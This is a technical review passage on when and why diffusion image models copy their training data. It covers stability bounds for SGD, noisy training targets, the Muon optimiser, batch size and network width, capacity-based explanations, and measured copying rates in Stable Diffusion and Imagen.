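Each training step draws a batch of b examples, then a diffusion time and Gaussian noise for each example. Farghly and colleagues write the gradient in a general form that draws the time and noise P times per example and averages all bP results. They point out that the randomness in the time and noise makes the gradient much noisier than in supervised learning, where the choice of examples is often the main source of randomness.

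Experiments that reduce gradient noise usually remove only part of it. Training on the full set at every step removes the randomness from sampling examples, and training at a single noise level removes the randomness from sampling diffusion times. The Gaussian noise is harder to remove because it determines both where the network makes its prediction and how far the target is from the best prediction there. In the two-point example, at σ = 2 and x = 0.2, the target is −1 or +1, while the best prediction is 0.05. Training could use 0.05 as the target every time, but the noisy points would still vary from step to step.

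### Two runs that differ in one example

Hardt, Recht and Singer (*Train faster, generalize better*, 2015) showed how to bound the influence of one example on a model trained by SGD. They imagine two runs on data sets that differ in a single example. Both runs start from the same weights and draw the same positions in the data set at every step, so they stay identical until they draw the position where the data sets differ.

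Suppose each step uses one example, and no example's gradient is longer than L. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example. If the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl) and the learning rate η is not too large, this step cannot move the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, the runs draw the differing example, and the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL. After τ steps, the expected distance is at most 2ηLτ/n, so the expected losses on any example differ by at most

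2ηL²τ/n.

With L = 1, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 1 after 50 passes. Doubling the amount of data doubles the number of steps the bound takes to reach the same value, as in the linear law. Batch size cancels out because a batch of b examples contains the differing one with probability b/n, but that example contributes only 1/b of the gradient.

Neural networks do not have convex losses. If β bounds the curvature of the loss, a step on the same example can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + ηβ. If ηβ = 0.01, then 10,000 such steps could multiply it by about 10⁴³. Hardt and colleagues control this growth in two ways. First, the runs are unlikely to use the differing example early. With n = 50,000 and one example per step, the chance of using it in the first 5,000 steps is at most 10%. Second, the learning rate falls over time,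 so the distance grows more slowly once the runs have separated. If η = 1/(βk) at step k, a difference that arises at step 5,000 grows at most about 200-fold by step one million.

With these two ingredients, Hardt and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test loss still shrinks to zero as n grows, even if the number of steps grows slightly faster than n. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses the same question for the optimiser used in the CelebA experiments. However, the early period without differences is short in most image training. With batches of 128, a run goes through 50,000 images in 391 steps.

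### The bound for diffusion models

Farghly and colleagues adapt this argument to score stability δ, the average change in the learned score when one training example changes. Their optimiser updates the weights θ by

θ_new = (1 − ηλ)θ − η Clip(g),

where λ is the strength of weight decay and Clip shortens the gradient g to length C if it is longer. Developers use both devices to keep training from becoming unstable. The learning rate at step k must be at most η₀/k, with η₀ below 1/λ. Leaving out factors that do not involve n, b or τ, the result is

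δ² ≲ bτ^a/n, with a = η₀υ/(1 + η₀υ).

The number υ increases with the score's sensitivity to the weights and decreases with weight decay. If η₀υ = 1, the exponent a is 1/2. The table gives the bound for this case, with n = 50,000 and b = 128.

| Steps τ | Passes through the data | Bound on δ², without constants | Sum of the learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26 | 0.26 | 9.8 η₀ |
| 100,000 | 256 | 0.81 | 12.1 η₀ |
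| 1,000,000 | 2,560 | 2.6 | 14.4 η₀ |

Because the constants are missing, a value of 2.6 has no absolute meaning, but the table shows how the guarantee weakens as training gets longer. The last column shows how restrictive the schedule is. A run of a million steps is 100 times as long as one of 10,000, but its learning rates add up to only 1.5 times as much, so most of the extra steps hardly change the weights. The theorem does not cover the CelebA runs by Bonnaire and colleagues, who kept the learning rate at 0.01 throughout.

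Clipping and weight decay prevent the two runs from separating without limit. If the weights start within a distance C/λ of zero, they stay within it, because beyond that distance the decay is stronger than any clipped gradient. By the theorem, the separation also shrinks as n grows, if b is much smaller than n. When every batch is the full training set, the two runs differ from the first step and b/n equals 1, so more data no longer improves the bound. Copying still starts later with more data in full-batch experiments, so the delay must have a cause that this proof does not capture.

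### How noise can bring the runs back together

Farghly and colleagues also prove a bound that stops growing as the number of training steps increases. It relies on the randomness of the diffusion times and Gaussian noise drawn during training. If this randomness keeps perturbing the weights, the effect of having trained earlier on one example rather than another gradually fades.

The proof builds on a technique called reflection coupling, which gives the two runs mirrored noise instead of the same noise. If a single weight differs by 1 between the runs, mirrored noise might change this difference to 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average difference is still 1, but the average of its square root falls to about 0.97. On a suitable scale like this, the difference shrinks on average at each step, while weight decay keeps it from becoming very large. Batches that contain the differing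 example push the runs apart, so the difference settles at a level where this push balances the shrinkage.

In simplified form, the bound is

δ² ≲ (A/n) e^E min(Σηₖ, e^E), with E = cPbC²/(ηλ²).

Here Σηₖ is the sum of the learning rates, η is the smallest of them, and A and c contain the remaining factors. For a long run, the minimum is e^E, so the bound contains e^(2E) and no longer depends on the number of steps. If E were 10, that factor would be about 5 × 10⁸. Halving the learning rate would double E and raise the factor to about 2 × 10¹⁷. The size of E for a real network is unknown without an estimate of c. Still, a guarantee this sensitive to the settings is unlikely to be useful.

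The theorem applies to a simplified optimiser in which the noise in each step is exactly Gaussian. Farghly and colleagues justify this simplification when P, the number of draws each gradient averages per example, is large. But a large P also weakens the noise and makes E larger, and developers often use only one draw per example.

The theorem also assumes that each training example, by itself, produces gradient noise in every direction of the weights that affects the score. This seems especially doubtful for copying, which probably depends on many directions that alter the score only near one photograph. Noisy versions of the other photographs would produce almost no gradient noise in such a direction. The theorem could still hold with a tiny lower limit on the noise, but its constants would be even larger.

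### Gradient size and the training path

Information theory gives another way to bound the optimiser's effect. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, split the error of a learned score into three parts. The first is its distance from the empirical score on the training data. The second depends only on the data set and the forward process, and is zero or negative on average. The third is the gap between the loss on new examples and the training loss. If the learned score matches the empirical score exactly, the first part is zero, so any remaining error comes mainly from the third.

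They bound the gap for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of SGD that adds Gaussian noise to every update. Larger gradients let the final weights carry more information about the training data, and the added noise hides some of it. Using an earlier theorem by Mou and colleagues, they obtain a bound that, without weight decay and up to constants and a term for statistical confidence, is of order

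√(ηβG/n).

G is the sum of the squared gradient lengths over all steps, and β is now the inverse temperature, which is larger when the added noise is weaker. If the gradients stay about the same length, G grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the bound again reaches a given level after a number of steps proportional to n.

Dupuis and colleagues tested the bound on data from nine Gaussian clusters in four dimensions. It was larger than the measured gap but rose and fell with it, most clearly when the added noise was weak. They also trained image models on pictures of butterflies and flowers using Adam, to which the theorem does not apply. For these models, they replaced β with b/η, a rough estimate of the noise in ordinary training, and averaged the squared gradients over the last 200 steps. The result correlated strongly with the gap across learning rates and batch sizes. For MNIST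 digits, the correlation was strong for most settings but weaker for models that had not converged.

Dupuis and colleagues' second measure was the length of the shortest tree of straight lines connecting all the weight vectors the optimiser visited late in training. This length also followed the gap closely for butterflies and flowers. The theorem behind it also includes a term for the information shared between these weight vectors and the training data, but the team could not estimate that term.

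These correlations do not show that small gradients or short paths prevent overfitting, because changing the learning rate or batch size affects the gradients, the path and the training loss together. Dupuis and colleagues report that the correlation with gradient length is related to the training loss. They also measured the gap in loss, not the number of copies.

### Full batches and Adam

Bonnaire and colleagues trained on full batches of 128 to 512 faces, which removed only the random choice of examples, since each face still received fresh noise and a new diffusion time. Favero and colleagues removed more randomness by training a small ReLU network on full batches with a single noise level per run. The linear law held in both cases.

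When Bonnaire and colleagues repeated their Gaussian-mixture experiment with Adam instead of SGD, both learning and copying took far fewer steps, but τ_mem was still proportional to n. The two optimisers had different learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Adam's update rule.

Favero and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving each optimiser the largest learning rate at which the training loss reliably converged. In the small ReLU network, the curves for different training sets lined up under both optimisers when plotted against τ/n, and the optimisers differed only by a constant factor. For a model trained on 2,048 strings from an artificial grammar, the copying curves for Adam and SGD almost coincided. The size of this factor therefore depends on the task as well as the optimiser.

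The choice of optimiser may partly explain why the number of steps per example before copying begins varies so much between experiments. The highest figure came from SGD with momentum, while Favero and colleagues used Adam for their CIFAR-10 models. The networks and batch sizes also differed, so the optimiser may not be the main reason.

### Do noisy targets help a model fill the gaps?

Vastola (2025) argues in *Generalization through variance* that randomness in the training target is a major cause of generalisation. The target is most uncertain between training examples, where a noisy point could have come from either one. For two training points at −1 and +1 with σ = 0.3, the variance of the score target is about 123 at the midpoint, 6 at x = 0.2 and 10⁻⁷ at x = 1. A model trained on a limited number of noisy examples will make its largest errors in the gaps between training points, and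 those errors could lead it to generate new samples.

Vastola works out what such a model generates on average over many training runs. Its samples behave as if the sampler followed the exact empirical score with an added random push, which is strongest where the target is most uncertain. Without the push, the samples would be training examples. If the data lie on a surface, the push acts mainly along it, so the new samples should stay near the surface. The push is weak near a training example that is far from all the others, which suggests that models copy unusual examples more readily.

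In one experiment, Vastola trained 100 linear models on noisy versions of the points −1, 0 and +1. The average distribution of their samples partly filled the gaps between the points. The gaps filled more when the models had more features per noisy example and when the cut-off ε was larger, but the setting that filled them most did not clearly give the best distribution. In a second experiment, which used the corners of a square as training points, some models filled in the sides and others filled in a cross, depending on their features and the orientation of the data. Noisy targets can therefore create new samples, but they do not ensure that the samples are realistic.

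For these linear models, the strength of the push is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of noisy examples used in training. If we use parameters as a rough stand-in for features, the ratio for the CIFAR-10 model of Karras and colleagues was 0.28, since it had 56 million parameters and was trained on 200 million noisy examples. With ten times as much training, the ratio would fall to 0.028. This fits the observation that copying appears late in training, but the ratio does not include the number of distinct images n, so it does not directly explain the linear law. Vastola leaves out realistic architectures and most of the effects of learning over time.

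Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, argue that noisy targets matter little for images. They study flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. The target stays random through much of this process for 50,000 points in two dimensions, but not for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Once the noise level σ is below about 4, a noisy image can almost always be traced to its source, so the random target is nearly the same as the exact one. Vastola's examples in one and two dimensions may therefore exaggerate the effect of noisy targets.

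Bertrand and colleagues then reduced the variance of the targets without changing the exact minimiser. For each noisy image, they averaged the targets of up to 1,000 training images, weighted by how likely each was to be the source, and always included the true source. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the models were at least as good as with ordinary targets, and averaging over more images improved FID slightly.

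This is good evidence that image quality does not depend on noisy targets, but weaker evidence about copying, because FID barely detects copies. Bertrand and colleagues found a model that had a low FID on test images but copied its training data. The averaging also leaves some randomness in the targets. Suppose only two of the 50,000 images could plausibly have produced a noisy image. The program always includes the true source in the average, but a random selection of about 1,000 images misses the other one roughly 98% of the time. The target is then as random as it was without averaging, and this happens in the gaps where Vastola expects the noise to help.

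A separate experiment supports Bertrand and colleagues more strongly. They started sampling with the exact formula and switched to the trained network at different noise levels. Switching at σ = 4 or above produced images as different from the training set as those from the network alone, but switching at σ = 1.5 produced nearly the same training image as the formula would have. To generate new images, the network therefore has to depart from the formula at noise levels where the targets for training images are nearly certain.

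The two positions are partly compatible. Noisy targets can help when the data have few dimensions or the model sees few noise draws. George, Veiga and Macris found that a single fixed noise draw per example gave much less overfitting than the exact average. For images and long training, the evidence favours Bertrand and colleagues. But they compared the targets at noisy versions of training images, and a sampler can pass through regions that training rarely reaches. They acknowledge that they did not establish what the network learns in those regions.

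### Muon

Muon changes the direction of each update as well as its size. It treats each layer's update as a matrix and makes its singular values, the strengths of the update in different directions, approximately equal. If the strengths are 1 and 0.01, SGD with momentum moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, whereas Muon moves about equally far in both. Gradient descent is slow to make the adjustments specific to single examples because their gradients are small, so Muon could speed up copying.

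Wang, Wang and Cai (2026), in *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested this in a random-feature model. Under gradient flow, τ_mem grew roughly in proportion to n. Under Muon, it grew only as about n^0.2 for data in 64 dimensions, so eight times as much data delayed copying by a factor of about 1.5. In 16 dimensions, the exponent was about 0.6. Their theory attributes the difference to how far the weights must move in each direction. Gradient flow slows down in directions with small eigenvalues, but an idealised Muon moves at constant speed in every direction. When the part specific to the training set is spread over more directions, the weights have less far to move in each one and the model learns that part sooner.

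Adam also rescales updates, but the linear law still held with it in the experiments above. One likely reason is that Adam rescales each weight separately, whereas Muon acts on the directions of the whole weight matrix. A slow direction usually combines many weights that also contribute to fast directions, so rescaling those weights individually does not necessarily speed up learning along the slow direction.

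The stability argument in Hardt and colleagues' *Train faster, generalize better* does not carry over directly to Muon, because it relies on similar gradients producing similar updates. For a single weight, Muon equalises the strengths, which leaves only the sign of the gradient, so gradients of +0.001 and −0.001 produce full steps in opposite directions. Faster training can then increase the model's dependence on individual examples rather than reduce it.

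Wang, Wang and Cai propose using Muon until the samples reach a chosen quality, then gradually replacing it with ordinary momentum. In their theory, this restores a delay proportional to n if the model has not learned too much of the part specific to its training examples. They trained a U-Net with 6.5 million parameters on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The combined method reached the quality target as soon as Muon did, and the interval before 5% of samples were copies was 8.3 times as long. With checkpoints chosen under the same limit on copying, the combined method had an FID of 75.6, compared with 79.4 for SGD. Both values are poor for CIFAR-10, and they tested only two data set sizes, too few to establish how τ_mem scales for a U-Net.

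The question matters because developers already use Muon for large models. *CMuon* (2026) describes HunyuanVideo 1.5, a video model with 8.3 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower training loss on this model in half as many steps as AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters had a lower validation loss with Muon than with AdamW after the same number of steps. Their best scores on FD-DINO, a measure similar to FID, were 13% to 19% better. AdamW still reached intermediate losses sooner, because each Muon step takes longer.

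Muon's advantage varies between settings. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) found almost no difference in final accuracy between Muon and SGD with momentum for a small image classifier, but a large difference for language models. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) recommends Muon as an alternative to AdamW but does not settle why the optimisers perform differently. It also found that some learning-rate schedules gave a good loss but worse samples, so comparing losses alone can be misleading.

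A rough extrapolation from the onset that Sule and colleagues measured on CelebA suggests that, with an exponent of 0.2, copying would begin at about one million steps for a billion images, compared with 10 billion under the linear law. One million steps is still more than the 60,000 in *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, and the exponent comes from a random-feature model that may be a poor guide to large networks. But a developer who switches from Adam to Muon should measure τ_mem again for several training-set sizes, since the exponent may change as well as the constant.

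## How do training settings and model size combine?

Most of the experiments described so far varied one or two settings and differed from one another in almost everything else. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Marion and Wu varied the number of training images, the network size, the batch size and the learning rate. Finding a suitable set-up took some work, because models trained on very few images copy readily but never produce good new samples, while models trained on large data sets produce good samples but don't start copying within a practical training time.

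### Four settings, one at a time

For each run, they recorded when the test loss separated from the training loss, which they take as the onset of copying. They also recorded the best fidelity the model reached before that point. They measured fidelity with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects image features from the Inception network onto many directions and compares the generated and real distributions along each one.

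| Increase in | Range | Steps before copying | Best fidelity before copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images n | 2,048 to 16,384 | more, in proportion to n | better |
| Parameters p | 3 to 201 million | fewer | better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | fewer, in inverse proportion | worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | fewer, but less than in proportion | better |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile with classical learning theory, in which the ratio of parameters to examples governs overfitting. Halving the network's parameters and doubling the data change that ratio equally, and both delay copying, but the smaller network reduces fidelity while the larger data set improves it. Marion and Wu conclude that the optimiser's path matters in a way that no capacity ratio describes.

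Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, and a higher learning rate makes each noisy step longer, so both increase the random motion of the weights. If both settings improve fidelity through this motion, changing them together may help less than the separate results suggest. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because they changed one setting at a time and covered only 14 of the 320 possible combinations. There is also little room to raise the learning rate further, since training diverged at values above the largest one tested. Batch size had almost no effect on how fast copies accumulated after the onset, although one might expect noisier gradients to slow this.

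### What distances between distributions miss

Before running the experiments, Marion and Wu sketched the curves they expected, in which the distance between the generated and real distributions fell while the model generalised, then rose once it began to copy training data. The actual curves differed in two ways.

Surprisingly, the model's distances to the training and test sets stayed almost equal even after copying began. The triangle inequality limits the difference between these distances to the distance between the two sets. If the sets are 0.1 apart, a model at distance 2 from one must be between 1.9 and 2.1 from the other, and even a model that reproduces its training set exactly is only 0.1 from the test set. Because the sets are close together, the difference is always too small to show copying clearly. This applies to any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so choosing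 better image features would not solve the problem.

Copying affects test loss, but test loss is a poor measure of how good the images look. Developers often improve their images with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of a label or prompt, even though this makes the model's likelihood worse.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, propose a distance that can measure novelty as well as fidelity. They give two deterministic samplers the same starting noise and measure the distance between the resulting images in the feature space of a copy-detection network. Comparing the model with a sampler that follows the empirical score measures copying, and comparing it with one that follows the population score measures generalisation. The second comparison requires a known population score,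 which a teacher model can provide in distillation. For photographs, the nearest substitute is a comparison between two models trained on separate sets of images.

The other surprise was that FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance both fell, rose and fell again. This resembles double descent in supervised learning, except that double descent appears as a gap between training and test performance, while here the distances to the training and test sets rose and fell together. The model's training loss was low even when the distribution it generated was far from the real one. Marion and Wu suspect that the dynamics of optimisation cause the pattern, although it did not appear on ImageNet.

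Zhang and colleagues also report double descent during training, in distilled models with plenty of data. With little data, their models generalised first and then memorised. Marion and Wu saw double descent in their default run, which used only 2,048 images, so the two observations may have different causes.

### The conflict over batch size

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, doubling the batch size halved the number of training steps before the model began copying, but two earlier groups had concluded that batch size hardly matters. The table compares the experiments.

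| | Marion and Wu | Favero and colleagues | Bonnaire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2,048 photographs | 128 Gaussian points | 128 to 512 faces; also a Gaussian mixture |
| Network | U-Net, 93 million parameters | one hidden layer of 8,192 units | U-Net; small residual network for the mixture |
| Optimiser | Adam | SGD | SGD with momentum; also Adam for the mixture |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | 8 to 128 | the full set |
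| Batch as share of data | 0.8% to 6% | 6% to 100% | 100% |
| Evidence of onset | test and training losses separate | the same, at a single noise level | copies among the samples |
| Result | steps inversely proportional to batch size | no effect of batch size | steps proportional to n |

Bonnaire and colleagues' evidence is indirect because they did not vary the batch size at a fixed training set size n. When each batch was the full training set, the number of steps before copying grew in proportion to n. If that number were proportional to n divided by the batch size, it would have been the same for every n.

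The definition of onset is unlikely to explain the conflict. Favero and colleagues also looked for the point where the losses separate. To produce the difference, the lag between that point and the first copies would have to change eightfold with batch size.

The choice of optimiser could explain part of it. With SGD, the expected update is the same for any batch size. Adam divides the average gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If g is the true gradient for one weight, s the spread of the gradient between single examples and b the batch size, Adam moves that weight on average by roughly

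ηg / √(g² + s²/b).

When noise dominates, this is close to ηg√b/s, so larger batches speed up learning. Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 would make learning √8, or about 2.8, times faster, but Marion and Wu saw a factor of about eight. Once the batch is large enough for g² to dominate, batch size no longer affects the speed. That may have been the case when Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the Gaussian mixture with Adam and full batches, since the onset was still proportional to n.

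The range of batch sizes may matter as much as the optimiser. The smallest batches in the shallow-network experiment were about the same share of the training set as the largest batches in the CIFAR-10 experiment. A large U-Net trained on 16 photographs at a time, at random noise levels, probably has much noisier gradients than a shallow network trained on Gaussian points at one noise level. Larger batches might therefore make copying start earlier while the gradients are very noisy, but have little effect once averaging has removed most of the noise. This would fit all three sets of results, although it doesn't explain why the factor was eight rather than 2.8. Training the same U-Net with batches from 16 up to the full 2,048 images, using both optimisers, would test this explanation.

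In an older experiment on CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues found more copying with larger batches, but they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so either change could be responsible.

The right stopping time depends on whether batch size affects when copying begins. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, copying began after a roughly constant number of passes through the data, whatever the batch size or the number of images. If that pattern holds, a developer who moves from batches of 16 to batches of 128 would have to stop after an eighth as many steps. If batch size has no effect, the developer can stop after the same number of steps as before. Until someone resolves this conflict, stopping earlier is the safer choice against copying, though it may reduce quality.

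### Wider networks do everything sooner

Bonnaire and colleagues measured how model size affects both ends of the safe window. They set the base width W of their U-Net, the number of channels in its first layers, to 16, 32 and 64, which gave 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved both τ_gen and τ_mem. Image quality settled at about 3,000,000/W steps. Copying began at about 300n steps for W = 32, so it should begin at about 9,600n/W steps for other widths. For n = 1,024 faces, these formulas give the following times.

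| Width W | Parameters | τ_gen | τ_mem for 1,024 faces | τ_mem / τ_gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 188,000 | 614,000 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 | 307,000 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 | 154,000 | 3.3 |

Larger networks do not reduce the ratio between the two times, so the smallest training set with a safe window, a little over 300 faces, is about the same for all three networks. But the window ends earlier in larger networks, so a developer who found that 190,000 steps worked well at W = 32 and kept that number after doubling the width would stop training after copying had begun.

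The scaling may arise more because wider networks learn faster than because they have more capacity. In an ordinary network, every unit contributes to how much one optimiser step changes the output, so a wider network learns faster at the same learning rate. A higher learning rate would also shorten both times by the same factor. The random-feature model divides its output by √p, which cancels this effect, and its τ_mem does not depend on the number of features when features far outnumber examples. If this explanation is right, a developer could keep the original stopping time by lowering the learning rate as the network got wider. The evidence covers only three widths, all trained with SGD, which is too few to be sure.

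### Cannot copy, or has not copied yet

A model that produces no copies may be unable to represent the empirical score, or it may not have trained for long enough. Bonnaire and colleagues separate these cases in a phase diagram, with the number of training images n on one axis and the number of parameters p on the other. When n exceeds a threshold n*(p), the network is too small to fit the empirical score and never copies, however long it trains, which they call architectural regularisation. Below the threshold, the network eventually copies, but if n is large enough, it first goes through a period when it generates good new images, which they call dynamical regularisation. When n is smaller still, copying begins before the images are good.

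To draw part of the diagram for real networks, the researchers stopped training at τ_gen, 3τ_gen and 8τ_gen and found the smallest n that gave no copies at each stopping time. The linear law predicts about 310, 940 and 2,500 faces. The boundary moves up as training gets longer, and the researchers expect it to converge on n*(p). They did not reach that limit, so the threshold for these U-Nets is unknown. For the random-feature model, it is at n = p.

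Further training can push a network that has not yet copied its training set past τ_mem, whereas fine-tuning a network that cannot copy the set carries little risk of copying it. Both networks can have a copy count of zero, so only longer training can tell them apart, and for a large data set that may take too much compute.

### The case for capacity

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the most precise account based on capacity. Their data come from a mixture of K Gaussian clusters. Their model is the exact denoiser for a mixture of M clusters, rather than a neural network, and they train the clusters' centres and width by gradient descent. The model can learn the true distribution when M = K, and when M equals the number of training examples, n, it can place one very narrow cluster on each example and copy them all. Capacity here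 therefore means the number of training examples the model can store.

They suggest that training ends in whichever solution has the lower training loss. One candidate is the true denoiser, which makes a moderate error on every example. The other stores M training examples, reproduces those almost perfectly and does badly on the rest. If v is the variance within a cluster, the two have equal loss at noise level σ when

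M/n = 1 − 1/(C(1 + v/σ²)),

where C is a constant between 1 and 2. With C = 1, v = 1 and σ = 0.5, this gives M = 0.8n. A model with room for fewer than 80% of the examples would do better to learn the true distribution, and one with more room would do better to copy.

Real training averages over noise levels, and the crossover depends on how much weight each level gets. Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights to match the transitions they measured in trained models, and predicted a crossover at 0.8n for every combination of n, K and dimension. The prediction was within one or two clusters of the measured value, including for combinations they had not used in the fit. This strongly supports a crossover proportional to n, but the factor of 0.8 is weaker evidence for the theory because it comes from the fit. They saw a similar transition with synthetic images, made by colouring clothing pictures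 at random, but did not test U-Nets.

The effect of model size also depends on other settings. In experiments on Gaussian mixtures, *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that wide networks did well with 10,000 examples. With 3,200 examples, wide networks or weak weight decay led to a lot of copying, which a suitable width and stronger decay prevented. Weight decay may matter less for images, since Gu and colleagues found that values up to 0.001 had only a slight effect on CIFAR-10. In distillation, Zhang and colleagues found that generalisation depends on n/√p, so a network with four times as many parameters needs twice as much data.

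The main limit of the capacity account is that it compares the losses of two final solutions, so it cannot explain how long a model trains before it starts copying. The 500-million-parameter U-Nets of Favero and colleagues were large enough to copy their training images and eventually did, but they produced new images for a long time first.

### The case for architecture

A network's structure can also rule out copying. Kamb and Ganguli considered networks in which each output pixel depends only on a small patch of the noisy image and the same rule applies everywhere, as in a simple convolutional network. The best denoiser under these constraints compares patches of the noisy image with patches from the training set, rather than comparing whole images, so different parts of a sample can follow different training images.

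A training set of two images with two pixels each, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), shows the effect. A denoiser that takes both pixels as input produces one of these two images. A denoiser that takes one pixel at a time applies tanh(x/σ²) to it, so each pixel ends at +1 or −1 independently of the other. Half of its samples are (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), which are not in the training set. But if real images always have matching pixels, these new samples are wrong, so the benefit depends on whether patches in real images combine as freely as they do in the network's samples.

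Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, found a similar local tendency in several architectures. They combined exact denoisers for patches, without any training, and came closer to the outputs of trained networks than earlier methods had. Kadkhodaie and colleagues instead found that convolutional denoisers represent images with wave-like patterns that adapt to edges and shapes. They also found that networks trained on separate, sufficiently large sets of images learned nearly the same function.

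This is good evidence about what networks learn, but models that eventually copy their training data cannot be strictly local. U-Nets combine information from the whole image at their coarsest resolution, and many also use attention, which connects distant regions directly. The linear law also held for a text transformer, which has no convolutions. Architecture probably influences which new samples a model generates before τ_mem, while training time determines how long that period lasts. Marion and Wu hold a similar view, but they used only U-Nets because they found it hard to compare architectures fairly.

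### Is the absence of copying explained?

The conflict over batch size barely weakens Marion and Wu's claim that the linear law and early stopping largely explain why big models rarely copy. Even if copying depends on the number of passes and starts after only 100, a model that makes a few passes over a billion images would stop far too early to copy most of them.

Larger networks don't obviously undermine the argument either. A U-Net's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so a 4-billion-parameter version would be about 32 times as wide as the 4-million-parameter one. If τ_mem kept falling as 1/W, copying would begin at about 9 steps per image instead of 300, which is still more than 9 billion steps for a billion images. This extrapolates far beyond the three widths measured, but the trend would have to fail badly to change the conclusion.

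Limited capacity, as well as limited training time, may help explain why diffusion models copy little of their training data. A billion colour images at 256 × 256 pixels contain about 2 × 10¹⁴ values, roughly 20,000 times the number of parameters in a 10-billion-parameter model. Such a model could not store most of its training set, however long it trained. At that scale, both limits would lead to little copying, and separating their effects would require training far beyond any normal budget. The case for training time is much stronger when a large network is trained on a small data set, because capacity is not a limit there.

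Training images can also influence samples that are not copies. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) followed the set-up of Bonnaire and colleagues to train 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces. As training progressed, the networks at first generated increasingly similar faces from the same noise. Their outputs then began to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum, and some samples took on features of nearby training faces. By the distance-ratio test, fewer than 0.1% of samples were copies at any checkpoint.

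The denoisers changed in the same way. Early in training, the outputs of two networks differed equally on noisy versions of training images and unseen images. Later, the size of the difference depended on whether the images were in the training set, although the test loss was still falling. The same bias appeared with artificial data generated by a grammar, where the researchers could compare the network with the exact score. They attribute the bias to the network first learning broad structure that any sample of the data would reveal, then finer detail that depends increasingly on the particular training examples. That detail still improves predictions on new images, so the test loss keeps falling while the generated samples move closer to the training set.

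This finding most weakens the case for stopping at the minimum of the test loss. Marion and Wu find that copying begins before that minimum, where the training and test losses separate, and Favero and colleagues found that two networks agreed closely until about that point. Marion and Wu also state that any model stopped before copying begins produces new samples. That is true in the sense that the samples are not near-replicas of training examples, but a developer who works with private photographs would need a stricter test.

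## Why do large models still copy some training examples?

The linear law predicts when copying begins for a typical example, but large models have copied some training images much earlier than that. Two teams measured copying in early text-to-image models. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, 2022) compared 9,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion with less than 0.6% of its training data, and found that 1.88% of the generated images exceeded their threshold for similarity to a training image. A search of all the data would probably have found more. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, 2023) started from the training images and counted how many the models reproduced almost exactly.

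| Model | Training images tested | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | the 350,000 most duplicated | 109 | 0.03% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | the 10,000 most unusual | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | the 1,000 most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% |
| Imagen | the 500 most unusual | 3 | 0.6% |
| 16 small CIFAR-10 models | all 50,000 | 1,280 | 2.5% |

Imagen, a Google model, had 2 billion parameters compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million, and it trained for longer on less data. Carlini and colleagues think these differences explain why it copied more. The figures for duplicated images exaggerate the contrast, because Imagen was tested on its 1,000 most duplicated images and Stable Diffusion on its 350,000 most duplicated, a less extreme selection. The comparison on unusual images is fairer but uses only three images. Duplication may also explain much of the CIFAR-10 figure. López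 Amado and colleagues report that the images a public CIFAR-10 model reproduces belong to clusters of near-duplicates.

Newer audits mostly still test Stable Diffusion 1.4. One reason, given in *Finding DoRI* (2025), is that no other model had a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) tested 61 images from a benchmark of prompts known to trigger copying in that model. They certified 36 as memorised, using a procedure that keeps the expected share of false findings below 5%. A version more sensitive to occasional copying certified 46. Because the benchmark contains only images already suspected of being memorised, neither number shows what share of the training set was memorised. Memorisation rates for current image and video models do not appear to exist, so nobody outside the companies that build them can tell whether copying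 has become rarer.

### Images that occur many times

In the scorelet argument, the lower bound on an image's learning time falls by a factor of k if the training set contains k copies of it. This suggests that the network learns to reproduce the image about k times sooner, but the bound does not show when copying starts.

Suppose a model needs 10 training steps per example in its training set before it copies images that occur once. For a set of one million, that is 10 million steps. An image with 100 copies would need only 100,000. If training stopped at one million steps, the model would copy only images that occur more than ten times. This copying would be hard to detect from the gap between training and validation loss. A hundred images with 100 copies each make up 1% of the set, so memorising them perfectly could lower the average training loss by only about 1%.

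Duplicates differ from extra passes through the data, because extra passes repeat every image equally, whereas duplicates raise one image's share of the loss.

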